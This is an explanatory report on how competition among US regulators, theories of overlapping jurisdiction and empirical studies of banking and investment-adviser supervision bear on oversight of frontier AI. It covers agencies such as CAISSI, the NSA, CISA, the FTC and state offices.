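# Turf competition among regulators and its effect on oversight of frontier AI

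## What regulatory turf is, and which US bodies can act on frontier AI

Regulatory turf is what a government agency regards as its own: the subjects, products and companies over which it has legal authority, and the budget and staff that come with them. Agencies compete for turf, and they have the most to compete over when no existing law clearly assigns a new technology to any of them. Derivatives, online privacy and medical software are well-documented cases. Frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) is a current one.

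The United States has no single AI regulator. In *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, the legal scholars Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) saw no prospect of one in the short or medium term, and thought every federal agency would likely come to affect AI at least a little. Oversight therefore falls to agencies that mostly predate the technology, a few newer offices, and the states.

An agency's *jurisdiction* is its legal authority over a subject, a product or a company. Congress gives federal agencies their jurisdiction through laws called organic statutes, which set each agency's powers and their limits. Sharma and Rozenshtein give the example of the Federal Communications Commission, which might have authority over AI in telecommunications but would have none over AI in health care or finance.

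*Overlap* exists where two or more bodies have authority over the same conduct, as when a state trooper and a city police officer can both stop the same speeding driver. An *enforcement gap* is harmful or unlawful conduct that no body acts on, either because none has authority or because each leaves it to another. Overlap and gaps can occur together. A pothole on the line between two towns can go unrepaired for years while each road crew waits for the other. Giving a second agency authority over a problem therefore does not guarantee that anyone will deal with it. Sharma and Rozenshtein are mainly concerned with gaps in the law itself, which they expect to widen as courts read organic statutes more narrowly. Better-drafted statutes may not fix the separate problem of agencies waiting for each other.

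A company is *forum shopping* when it chooses the regulator, state or court it expects to treat it best. *Preemption* occurs when federal law displaces state law. For example, a cereal maker can print one nutrition label for the whole country because federal law bars states from requiring a different one.

### Reaching for a task and pushing it away

Turf competition is rivalry between government bodies to gain, keep or avoid sharing jurisdiction, budget or influence. In the familiar case, two agencies seek the same new task because it can bring money, staff and a say in later decisions.

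Agencies also try to avoid some tasks, such as those that come without funds, pull staff off work they value, or carry a high risk of public blame. They can read their own statutes narrowly, suggest that another body is better placed, or wait. This is also turf behavior, because the agency is still guarding its position against another body. Companies may face duplicate or conflicting demands when two agencies want the same task, and may hear from neither when both avoid it.

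If a criminal used an AI model to break into a hospital's network, a consumer-protection agency, a cybersecurity agency and a health agency could each find a reason to claim the matter or to disclaim it. The same agency, under the same statute, might claim it if Congress were about to fund a new testing program, and disclaim it if patients had been harmed and the break-in were already on the evening news.

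### A test for turf competition

Rivalry between agencies is only one cause of weak oversight, and it is easy to over-diagnose because almost any failure involving two agencies can look like a turf war. A useful test is whether the dispute would remain if both agencies wanted the same policy.

Suppose two departments are arguing over where AI developers should report security breaches, but both prefer the same rule, with the same deadline, form and penalties. If either would be content to let the other run the system, the argument was about policy. If each still insists that the reports come to its own office, or that they go to the other's, the argument is about turf.

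Another rival explanation is a missing law. If no statute gives anyone authority, the two departments could agree about everything and still be unable to act. This problem often occurs alongside turf competition, because a vague or absent statute leaves agencies room to argue, so anyone who blames one should check for the other.

An agency that is short of staff can look like it is avoiding cases. Sharma and Rozenshtein describe many agencies as chronically underfunded, and note that private employers outbid them for AI specialists. More funding would help an agency that declines a case because it has too few engineers, but probably wouldn't change the decision of one that declines because it fears blame.

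Presidential control is harder to distinguish from turf competition. Political appointees lead many agencies, and a new administration can reverse their priorities within months. If the White House tells one agency to stand down and another to take over, the result looks like a turf victory but may reflect only the president's preference. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether either agency lobbied for the instruction, which is seldom clear from the public record early on.

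The test has weaknesses. Nobody can run it, so analysts have to infer the answer from draft rules, testimony, budget requests and what the agencies did after they had settled the policy. Officials rarely admit to wanting turf. They justify their claims to jurisdiction by the public interest, often sincerely. An intelligence agency and a consumer-protection agency will also tend to want different things from the same AI model because their missions differ, and assuming that they have identical preferences leaves out part of the reason for having both.

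The test works poorly when two agencies agree on policy today but still fight over who decides, because each expects to disagree with the other later. This is turf competition by the definition above, but the motive is policy. Most real disputes are probably mixtures of this sort, so it makes more sense to ask how much of a dispute would remain if the agencies agreed on policy than to classify each dispute as either turf or policy.

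### Who can act on frontier AI, and with what power

Agencies' powers differ a good deal in strength. Sharma and Rozenshtein describe four main ones. Agencies can write rules with the force of law, decide individual cases, investigate companies by subpoena and audit, and enforce the law through fines, settlements and lawsuits. There is also "soft law", the standards and guidelines that companies often adopt without a legal duty to.

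The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, relies mainly on soft law. Sharma and Rozenshtein group it with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of Homeland Security that defends civilian networks, as agencies without direct powers to investigate, make rules or enforce them. This slightly understates CISA's powers. It can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies, and in a 2022 statute Congress told it to write incident-reporting rules for operators of critical infrastructure. Congress did not design either power with AI developers in mind.

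It also matters whether a task comes from Congress or from the president. A president can use an executive order to tell agencies how to use their existing authority, but not to create new authority over private companies. Much of the federal work specific to frontier models rests on Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence agency, decides which models have cyber capabilities advanced enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director must first consult several other offices, but the NSA is the *lead agency* here, meaning the one that decides when several have an interest.

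Developers can choose whether to give the government early access to such models, for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Trump also ruled out reading these provisions as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. However, developers cannot opt out of the assessment and may never learn the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). A model can therefore be designated without its developer's consent, although the order attaches no duty to the designation.

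In the table, "binding" means that a company can face legal consequences for refusing.

| Body | What it can do | Source of the power | Binding on companies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI and NIST (Commerce) | Test models; write guidelines; help industry develop standards | Agreements with developers; NIST's general standards role | No, voluntary |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce) | License exports of advanced chips and other controlled technology | Export-control statute | Yes |
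| NSA (Pentagon) | Assess models' cyber capabilities; designate covered frontier models | Executive Order 14409 | Designation needs no consent; access to models is voluntary |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | Direct civilian agencies' cyber defenses; help design the early-access framework | Statute; Executive Order 14409 | Directives bind federal agencies; the framework is voluntary |
| Treasury | Lead a clearinghouse for software flaws; help design the framework; screen certain investments | Executive Order 14409; investment statutes | Clearinghouse and framework voluntary; investment rules binding |
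| Pentagon | Set terms for the AI it buys; exclude suppliers it judges a security risk | Procurement law | Yes, for companies that sell to it |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigate and sue over unfair or deceptive practices | FTC Act | Yes |
| White House offices | Coordinate agencies; advise on designations | Presidential authority | No direct power over companies |
| State attorneys general | Sue under consumer-protection and frontier AI laws | State statutes | Yes |
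| State offices in California and New York | Receive developers' reports of serious incidents | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes, for developers the laws cover |

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has binding but narrow power over AI. A seller that needs an export license cannot lawfully ship without one, and the department has used this authority to approve sales of advanced Nvidia chips to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. This gives it considerable influence over who abroad can build large AI systems, but very little over how an American developer tests a model at home.

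The FTC, by contrast, has authority over a wide range of commercial conduct. It could investigate a developer that misdescribes its product's safety, but Congress did not write the FTC Act to address the dangers particular to frontier models. Two state offices come closest to being dedicated regulators backed by law: California's Office of Emergency Services, under SB 53, and an office within New York's Department of Financial Services, under the RAISE Act.

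The White House row covers the Office of Science and Technology Policy and the National Cyber Director, among others. In October 2026, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the administration's "AI czar". Clayton leads a task force that has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The position gives him influence over agencies but no legal power over developers. The table omits the Justice Department because its part in the order concerns people who misuse AI. Trump told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers.

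At the federal level, the binding powers over AI companies are mostly general ones, while the arrangements aimed at frontier models are mostly voluntary. A federal body therefore often stands to gain or lose access to models and a voice in decisions, but no power to give orders. These roles are easier to move than statutory authority because a president can reassign them with a signature.

### CAISSI's three names

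CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models, began as the US AI Safety Institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced the institute on November 1, 2023, during Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit* lists its first tasks as helping develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, developing standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing places where researchers could evaluate new risks.

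The institute was housed at NIST. According to NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*, it was created at President Joe Biden's direction to support the duties he had given the Commerce Department in an executive order on AI. Because no act of Congress created it, later officials could rename and redirect it without asking Congress. About a year after the announcement, the Commerce Department reported that the institute had signed testing and research agreements with leading AI companies and had tested one new advanced model before its release.

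On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the body's second name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The title of the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the center as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science", and Lutnick complained of regulation "under the guise of national security". The center's work changed less than the tone. FedScoop judged its primary role "more or less the same", and it stayed inside NIST.

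The third name followed an executive order of September 29, 2026, in which Trump told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". NIST's mission page for the unit is titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Dickey explained in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems as the old one.

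That mission page describes CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research. CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security, such as those involving cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign AI systems, including for backdoors, and represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. Authenticating AI-generated content, which was prominent in 2023, is no longer on the page.

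CAISI and the NSA both assess what AI models can do in cyber operations, but CAISI's assessments are unclassified and the NSA's are secret. Their work overlaps in the strict sense, which could be useful because two teams with different methods may catch different things.

It has become less clear who directs CAISSI day to day than where it sits on the organization chart. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to report to the science adviser Michael Kratsios and the National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited to co-manage the unit about six months earlier. The move would give CAISSI no new legal power. CAISSI can study a model like GLM-5.2 without anyone's permission because its Chinese developer, Z.ai, published the weights, the numbers that make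 the model run. It still needs an American developer's agreement to test that developer's unreleased models.

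## What theories of overlapping authority predict

Agencies turn down some tasks that come with money. Officials who wanted only larger budgets would accept almost any such task, so scholars of bureaucracy have looked for other motives as well.

### Why agencies defend territory

The economist Anthony Downs, in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), described government bureaus as holding territory in a space of policies. A bureau decides alone in its heartland and leads in the surrounding fringe, where others have some influence. Further out is a no-man's-land where several bureaus have influence and none dominates. A bureau that gives way at the fringe may find a rival closer to its heartland, so disputes that look petty to outsiders can matter a good deal to the people involved. New technologies tend to enlarge the no-man's-land. For example, signals intelligence is the NSA's heartland, but commercial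 AI models that can break into computer networks lie further out, where the Commerce Department and Homeland Security also have claims.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in *Bureaucracy* (1989) that agency heads often care more about autonomy than about money. He used "autonomy" to mean, roughly, a distinct jurisdiction with few rivals and few constraints from political superiors. He advised executives who want it to look for tasks that nobody else performs, fight organizations that try to take over their own, avoid tasks far from the agency's central mission, and "be wary of joint or cooperative ventures". J. Edgar Hoover followed much the same policy at the FBI, and kept the bureau out of narcotics enforcement for decades. The work would have brought money and agents, but also a risk of bribery that could have ruined the bureau's reputation.

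Daniel Carpenter, another political scientist, put reputation at the center of the theory. An agency's reputation is what legislators, courts, companies and the public believe about its "unique or separable capacities, roles, and obligations". Politicians find it harder to abolish or overrule an agency that is known for doing something no other body can do. Busuioc's *Friend or Foe?* uses this idea to explain when agencies cooperate. They tend to cooperate when joint work helps them with their core tasks and doesn't threaten their claim to a unique role. They resist joint work that would strengthen a rival, and avoid work that their audiences would hardly notice, especially if it is complex and a failure would be public.

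Busuioc applied the theory to two European Union agencies, Europol for policing and Frontex for border control. National police forces were reluctant to cooperate across a range of Europol's activities, while border authorities supported Frontex. The difference is surprising because both agencies deal with matters that national governments regard as sensitive, and many countries house their police and border services in one authority. Busuioc argues that national police lost some of what their reputations rested on when they worked with Europol, whereas Frontex helped border authorities do their own jobs without threatening their role.

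Two cases cannot rule out other explanations, and Busuioc chose them because their outcomes differed. Still, the theory is more useful than the claim that agencies always guard their turf, because it predicts which kinds of cooperation should fail. For AI, it implies that CAISSI would welcome classified threat information from the NSA, which it needs for its own evaluations, but would resist an NSA program of public testing for commercial models.

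### Insurance against one agency's failure

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau objected to administrative reformers' usual view that duplication is waste. Engineers build duplicate parts into cars and aircraft because any single part may fail, and Landau thought the same reasoning applied to government.

Suppose one agency has a 0.70 chance of catching a dangerous fault in a product. If a second agency is equally good and the two fail independently, both will miss the fault with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so at least one will catch it with probability 0.91. A third such agency would raise that probability to about 0.97, and each further agency would add less than the one before.

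Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, give the example of offshore drilling. If the Interior Department's ocean energy bureau is lax about safety standards, the Coast Guard may still find a violation when it inspects the same rig.

Independence is hard to achieve, however. Two agencies that rely on the same test results from a developer will tend to miss the same faults. If the correlation between their failures is 0.5, the pair catches a fault about 80% of the time, instead of the 91% expected under independence. If the correlation is perfect, the second agency catches nothing that the first missed. Jonathan Bendor, who developed Landau's argument more formally in *Parallel Systems* (1985) and applied it to public transit agencies, recognized that duplication can be worthwhile without full independence. A second agency helps as long as the two do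 not always fail together, which is a reason to prefer one with different methods, data and staff.

A deeper objection is that officials, unlike a car's brakes, may slacken when they have a backup. In *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, Ting (2003) pointed out that earlier work had treated agencies' performance as fixed. In Ting's game-theoretic model, a political principal, such as Congress, decides how many agencies will handle a task. The agencies have their own policy preferences and choose how much effort to make or what policy to pursue. Redundancy can help a principal whose agencies do not share its goals. It helps less if even one agency has preferences close to the principal's, and several agencies can do worse than one because each leaves the work to the others. A principal that can credibly take a task away from an agency may not need a second agency.

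A much simpler example than Ting's shows the problem. Suppose two agencies each gain 10 if at least one of them catches a fault. A thorough agency catches it with probability 0.70 and a relaxed one with probability 0.45, but being thorough lowers an agency's payoff by 2. An agency working alone will be thorough, because its expected payoff is then 7 − 2 = 5, against 4.5 if it relaxes. The table shows the results for agency A when agency B has the same authority.

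| Agency A | Agency B | Chance that someone catches the fault | A's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Thorough | 0.91 | 7.10 |
| Thorough | Relaxed | 0.84 | 6.35 |
| Relaxed | Thorough | 0.84 | 8.35 |
| Relaxed | Relaxed | 0.70 | 6.98 |

A is better off relaxing whatever B does, because A's extra effort matters only when B misses the fault. B faces the same choice, so both relax, and together they catch the fault with probability 1 − 0.55² ≈ 0.70, about the same as one thorough agency alone. Adding the second agency therefore doesn't improve detection, even though both agencies want the fault caught and each would be slightly better off if both were thorough. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

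The result depends on the numbers. If the burden of thoroughness were 0.5 instead of 2, both agencies would stay thorough and Landau's 0.91 would stand. The result also depends on the assumption that an agency cares only whether someone catches the fault, whereas Carpenter and Busuioc would say that agencies care very much who does.

### Why shared problems can go unregulated

In Ting's model, Congress assigns the task to at least one agency. In *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen distinguished whether Congress covers a whole problem from whether it gives each part it covers to one agency or several. He called the parts that no agency receives *underlap*. For example, three agencies might all be able to act on fraud by a company, while none has the authority to inspect its product before sale.

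Buzbee, another legal scholar, explained why a problem may go unregulated even when several bodies have the authority to act. He called this the "regulatory commons", after the shared pasture that herders overgraze because none of them bears all the damage. In a regulatory commons, the neglected resource is regulators' attention. Urban sprawl, one of Buzbee's examples, involves local zoning boards, state road builders and federal environmental officials, none of whom is clearly responsible for it.

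A regulator that shares authority with many others has little reason to act. Voters are unlikely to blame it for a problem that many regulators share responsibility for. If it does act, the others' decisions, which it cannot control, may make its rules ineffective, and it would have to share any credit. Buzbee therefore expected regulators to be especially reluctant to depart from the status quo when both the harm and the authority over it are widely dispersed.

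This conflicts with theories, many of them from economics, in which ambitious officials regulate too much. The two views may apply at different times. Before a visible disaster, officials can claim little credit for acting and lose little by doing nothing. Afterwards, any official who acts can get attention, and agencies that ignored the problem may suddenly compete for it.

Freeman and Rossi prefer the phrase "shared regulatory space" to "redundancy", because agencies with authority over the same problem rarely do exactly the same job. The Justice Department and the FTC both enforce antitrust law, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases. Other agencies have related roles in one system, as in food safety, where the Food and Drug Administration covers most products and the Agriculture Department covers meat and poultry. Sometimes agencies with different missions need each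 other's cooperation, as when border officers patrol land that conservation agencies manage. Some projects, such as a power line across federal land, need the approval of several agencies.

Requiring joint approval reverses Landau's arithmetic. If four agencies must all sign, and each has an independent 0.8 chance of finishing on time, the chance of a timely decision is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. But if a dangerous product needs approval from two agencies that each independently miss its fault with probability 0.3, it gets through only 9% of the time. Joint approval makes bad approvals less likely but slows good ones, so whether to add a veto depends on which error is worse. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law that Congress passed after the 2008 crisis, includes a milder arrangement that Gersen (2014), in *Administrative Law Goes to Wall Street*, calls "Mother-May-I", after the children's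 game in which players ask permission before they move.

Freeman and Rossi doubt that Congress could usually fix the problems of shared authority by merging agencies. Congressional committees want a share of any new program for the agencies they oversee, and will give it up only reluctantly. Overlap can also be a deliberate compromise. For example, lawmakers who want both clean cars and protection for existing carmakers may refuse to give emissions policy to either the environmental or the transportation agency alone, yet accept giving it to both, because they expect the agencies to settle somewhere in between. Merging the two would reopen the bargain. In a reply to Freeman and Rossi, Biber (2012) treated the balance between combining decisions and splitting them as a permanent question.

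### When a company can choose its regulator

So far the companies have been passive. In a forum-shopping model, they respond to differences between regulators, and the regulators respond to them.

Suppose complying with a strict regulator costs a company 10 and complying with a lenient one costs 6. Switching costs 3, for lawyers, new paperwork and perhaps a change to the product. The company would pay 9 in total if it switched, so it will leave unless the strict regulator cuts its burden to 9. In general, the strict regulator's burden can exceed its rival's by no more than the cost of switching. If the lenient regulator then cuts its burden to 5, the strict one must cut its own to 8. The process stops when a statute sets a floor, or when one regulator decides it would rather keep its rules than its jurisdiction over the company.

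The strict regulator might lower the company's burden without weakening protection, for example by dropping a duplicate form that costs the company 1. Strictness can also benefit the company. If customers trust the strict regulator's approval, and this trust is worth 2 to the company, the net cost of staying is 8 and the company has no reason to leave.

Li (2019) warns against equating competition between jurisdictions with competition between agencies inside one government, where officials may try to expand into each other's areas. The difference affects how much it costs a company to switch regulators. Moving a headquarters to another state is expensive, while changing a bank's charter, or describing a product so that it falls under another agency's statute, may take little more than legal work.

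These predictions assume that a company can choose its regulator, but often it cannot. The FTC and a state attorney general, for example, can both sue over the same false claim. When two regulators can each enforce their rules against the same conduct, the company must satisfy both, and the stricter rule usually determines what it does.

An AI developer has the most choice where federal oversight is voluntary, as with early access to models. It can work more closely with one testing office than with another. It can also avoid the Pentagon's contract terms by giving up Pentagon contracts. It has much less choice under a state law that applies to any model offered to the state's residents. Moving its offices would not help, and withdrawing from California might cost it 50 to save 4. A developer also cannot opt out of an NSA assessment.

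A company that cannot change its regulator under existing law can still lobby lawmakers to put a friendly agency in the lead or to preempt state law. Freeman and Rossi describe a version of this from the 2008 financial crisis, when large banks appealed to the Treasury and the Federal Reserve against the more aggressive Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The banks stayed under the same law and regulators, since they only needed a sympathetic agency with enough influence to hold back another one.

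### Why industries come to ask for federal rules

Companies that have long fought federal regulation sometimes start asking for it when states threaten to impose differing rules. E. Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian examined an early case in *Toward a Theory of Statutory Evolution* (1985), their account of how American environmental law became federal. Carmakers had little interest in national emissions standards until California adopted its own and other states threatened to follow with different ones. They then began to prefer a single federal standard to designing cars for several sets of rules. The federal law of 1967 barred states from setting their own emissions standards for new cars, with an exception for California.

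The carmakers could support a federal rule without changing their minds about regulation, because their position depended on the alternative. Suppose a federal rule would cost an industry $6 million. The industry will oppose it if the alternative is no rule, but support it if the alternative is a patchwork of state rules costing $9 million. Even then, it will try to get the cost of the federal rule down to $4 million.

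DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, applied similar reasoning to climate policy. States had adopted renewable-energy requirements, limits on power plants and vehicle emissions rules, and industry lobbyists were becoming more concerned. DeShazo and Freeman distinguish a federal *floor*, which sets a minimum and lets states go further, from a federal *ceiling*, which stops states from going further. Industry prefers a ceiling, and they call the effort to get one "defensive preemption".

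Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, offers a rival explanation in which the states themselves gained from federal law. Older, heavily developed states were already moving to control pollution, and federal minimum standards for air gave them a relative advantage by imposing costs on less developed competitors too. Both explanations can be partly right, but they suggest different laws. A federal floor helps states that want to restrain their competitors, but it would do almost nothing for a company that wants relief from strict states, which needs a ceiling.

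An industry's support for a federal bill is hard to interpret without knowing what the bill would do to state law and which federal agency would administer it. If the bill would shift authority from state officials to a federal agency, that agency and the industry both have a reason to support it, even if they later disagree about how strict the rules should be.

### Four ways that rivalry could weaken oversight

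Together, these theories predict gaps at the boundaries between agencies. The clearest evidence would be a case where two or more agencies knew about a harm and could have acted on it, but each said it was another agency's job. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam's argument that abdication is the most common result when Congress gives two agencies the same job.

Theories of overlapping authority also predict that companies will move toward lenient regulators where they can. Evidence of this would include a company changing its charter, product description or legal form in a way that does little except change its regulator, or a strict regulator relaxing its rules after companies leave or threaten to. A move made for tax reasons or to find engineers would not count, even if the company ends up under weaker rules.

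Companies and agencies are likely to form alliances where each can help the other win. The company gets a sympathetic regulator, and the agency gets an industry that will defend its jurisdiction in Congress. Shared policy views could produce the same alliance. One way to distinguish these explanations is to check whether the company supports the agency's authority in general or only its position on one rule. Unless the friendly agency can block the rest, dispersed authority can also work against such alliances, because a company has to win over more agencies.

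Finally, these theories predict delay. Agencies may spend months negotiating which of them has authority before anyone works on the decision itself, and each may wait to see whether another will risk acting first. A slow decision on a difficult technical question is weak evidence that overlapping authority caused the delay, unless the agencies keep arguing after they have agreed on the substance.

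### The opposite prediction, that rivalry raises effort

Rivalry could instead make agencies work harder. An agency is often embarrassed when another catches a fault it missed, because legislators and reporters will ask why it did not find the fault itself. The example of the two relaxed agencies left out this embarrassment. If it lowers an agency's payoff by 8, each agency does better by being thorough, whatever the other does, and the chance of catching the fault returns to 0.91. If it lowers the payoff by more than 10, the value of the catch itself, each agency has a stronger reason to be thorough than it would have working alone. If both raised their detection rates to 0.80, together they would catch 96% of faults.

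Gersen argued that Congress can use overlapping authority to encourage agencies to build expertise, because the one that becomes more capable may end up with more of the work. An agency that expects to lose a subject to a better-prepared rival has a reason to hire specialists and start studying it early. Overlap can also help Congress learn of failures without inspecting both agencies itself, because an agency that wants another's task will look for the other's mistakes and report them.

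If competition between agencies improves oversight, a second agency's entry into a field should lead to more inspections, earlier action or better technical work. Agencies would also publicize what their rivals had missed, and companies would find it harder to play one agency off against another. The quality of the extra work also matters, because two agencies competing for credit may both investigate the same famous company and leave a duller but more dangerous problem unexamined.

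Rivalry can raise agencies' effort only if outsiders can see who caught a fault and who missed it. They can see this reasonably well in lawsuits by the FTC and state attorneys general, which are public. The results of the NSA's assessments of AI models are secret, so rivalry between the NSA and CAISI may do less to raise effort than rivalry between the FTC and the states. Researchers have used a laboratory test of turf wars and field data to try to find out whether credit and blame outweigh the temptation to leave work to others.

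## What experiments and statistical studies have measured

Turf competition is hard to observe in real agencies. Officials seldom record that they kept a rival out of a case, and nobody can see what the two agencies would have done together. Researchers have therefore studied a laboratory game and financial firms whose regulator changed for reasons that had little to do with the firms' conduct. Most of the field evidence comes from finance because American banks and investment advisers are numerous, report a lot of data, and have both state and federal regulators.

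### Keeping a partner out of a project

In *Turf Wars*, Herrera, Reuben and Ting (2016) paid volunteers to play a game in pairs. One player, the originator, starts with control of a project and can keep it, hand it to the partner, or share it. Each player with control then decides whether to give up 220 points to work. Working adds to the project's output in proportion to the player's productivity. Both players earn something from the total output, and a separate prize stands for credit. An originator who keeps control gets the whole prize. If the two share control, they split the prize according to how much each produced.

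The experiment took place at Columbia University in 2013 with 192 volunteers. Each played 60 rounds, with a new partner and a randomly drawn role every time, and was paid for one round picked at random. The partner's productivity was always 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the originator's was 0.55, 0.75 or 0.95. The researchers also varied the prize's share of the total reward from 15% to 95% without changing the total, which made twelve combinations.

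An originator with a productivity of 0.75 faces the hardest choice. When the prize makes up 80% of the reward, that player can expect about 51 points from sharing control and 36.5 from keeping it, provided everyone with control works. When the prize makes up 95%, sharing brings about 42 points and keeping control brings 58, but keeping control also cuts the pair's combined earnings from 206 points to 65. Volunteers in this position largely followed these payoffs, keeping control at most 8% of the time when the prize was 80% of the reward or less, and 84% of the time when it was 95%.

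Weaker and stronger originators rarely kept control, whatever the size of the prize. The weaker ones would have lost money by working alone, and the stronger ones had an even chance against their partners in a larger project. The worst turf behavior therefore came from originators who were good enough to work alone but likely to be outperformed by a partner.

These results help to reconcile two predictions about rivalry, that it makes agencies work harder and that it makes them shut each other out. When the prize was small, many players with control did not work. Larger prizes led nearly all players with middling or high productivity to work, but the largest prize led players with control and middling productivity to exclude a more productive partner. Pairs earned 89% of the maximum where the model predicted that they would work together, and only 31% where it predicted a turf war.

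The 84% figure comes from only one of the twelve combinations, which each volunteer faced in about five rounds. Volunteers were also constantly rematched, so they could not retaliate or build reputations, whereas real agencies deal with each other for decades. And the originator had an absolute right to exclude the partner. A real agency can usually withhold information or invitations, but it cannot cancel another agency's statutory authority.

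Herrera and colleagues give a closer analogy from drug enforcement. In the 1970s the Drug Enforcement Administration divided its money for undercover purchases among regional offices according to their past arrests. James Q. Wilson pointed out that a single heroin network might interest six regions, each with a reason to keep its leads and informants to itself. The agency set up joint task forces in response, but regional offices were reluctant to lend them their best agents.

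### Two examiners for the same bank

A state-chartered bank in the United States has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Since the mid-1990s, the two have taken turns examining most healthy state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months. Each examination ends with a "CAMELS" rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst), named after its six components (capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk). A poor rating can raise a bank's insurance premiums and block its mergers.

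Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the supervisors' strictness between 1996 and 2010. Because the rotation follows a set schedule, a bank in difficulty cannot choose the softer supervisor, and each bank can be compared with itself under different supervisors. Such comparisons would ordinarily be misleading, because risky banks may seek out soft regulators.

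Federal examiners were stricter than state examiners under the same rules. They made 62% of all downgrades and 69% of those that left a bank with a rating of 3 or worse. The Federal Reserve differed from state examiners more than the FDIC did. State examiners partly reversed the federal decisions by upgrading banks more often. The gap between federal and state ratings was widest for the management component, where examiners have the most discretion.

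The typical effect was modest. In an average sequence, a first federal examination worsened ratings, on net, for about 7 banks in 100, and the state examination that followed improved them for about 5. Banks also held slightly more capital and reported more bad loans during federal turns, but their lending did not slow. Some banks seem to have put their books in order in the two quarters before federal examiners arrived, which would make the measured gap between federal and state examiners smaller than the true one.

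Some evidence suggests that stricter ratings catch real problems. Banks were 40% more likely to become "problem banks", rated 4 or 5, if their past federal ratings were worse than their state ratings by one standard deviation more than usual. The gap between federal and state ratings was also larger in states where more banks failed. Agarwal and colleagues caution against treating these patterns as causal, and note that the best rate of problem banks is above zero because an economy needs some risk-taking. The rotation excluded banks that already had poor ratings, so the study provides little evidence about how either supervisor handles a crisis.

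Examiners may also disagree because they know different things. Beyhaghi, Chae and colleagues (2026), in *Supervision as Information Production*, built a model that predicts supervisory ratings from public data with 70–80% accuracy, then studied where examiners departed from its predictions. Ratings stayed closer to the predictions when examiners had less access to private information, for example because they worked farther from the bank. Some disagreement between two supervisors therefore reflects the extra information a second supervisor is supposed to add. This probably doesn't explain most of the federal-state gap, because better information should lead to upgrades as well as downgrades, and federal examiners were stricter on average in most states.

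State supervisors were most lenient where local unemployment was high and where they had less money and fewer trained staff, and these conditions seem to explain their leniency. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the theory that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of jobs there. The findings show that two agencies can share a rulebook and a rating scale and still treat the companies they oversee differently. This is not turf competition in the narrow sense, because neither agency was trying to take the other's turn at examining banks.

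### Winning authority without the staff to use it

A change in who regulates investment advisers offers a test of what happens when authority moves from one level of government to another. The Dodd-Frank Act made the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) responsible for hedge funds and other private funds. To free up SEC staff, Congress moved advisers managing between $25 million and $100 million to state regulators from January 2012. The advisers' legal duties to their clients stayed the same. State officials had wanted this authority back since Congress took it from them in 1996, and the director of their national association said the 2008 financial crisis had given it "a great opportunity to make its case".

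Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, compared 2,089 firms that moved from SEC to state oversight with 4,683 that stayed with the SEC and managed less than $1 billion. Their data covered nearly 90,000 individual advisers from 2009 to 2014. In an average year, 1.07% of the advisers received at least one client complaint. After the transfer, the rate at firms that moved rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to firms that stayed, or about 30–40% of the average. Complaints were falling across the sample in these years, so this relative increase does not necessarily mean that the rate at firms that moved rose in absolute terms.

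Complaints alleging that advisers breached their duty to put clients first clearly increased, as did complaints claiming damages of $100,000 or more. Advisers seem to have become more careless or self-interested, but allegations of fraud did not rise significantly.

More complaints do not necessarily mean worse conduct. Reuter (2018), discussing an earlier version of the study in *Discussion of "Regulator Jurisdiction and Investment Adviser Misconduct"*, wrote that a change of regulator could alter how often misconduct comes to light and how often innocent advisers are accused. A conscientious state office might produce more complaints by encouraging clients to come forward.

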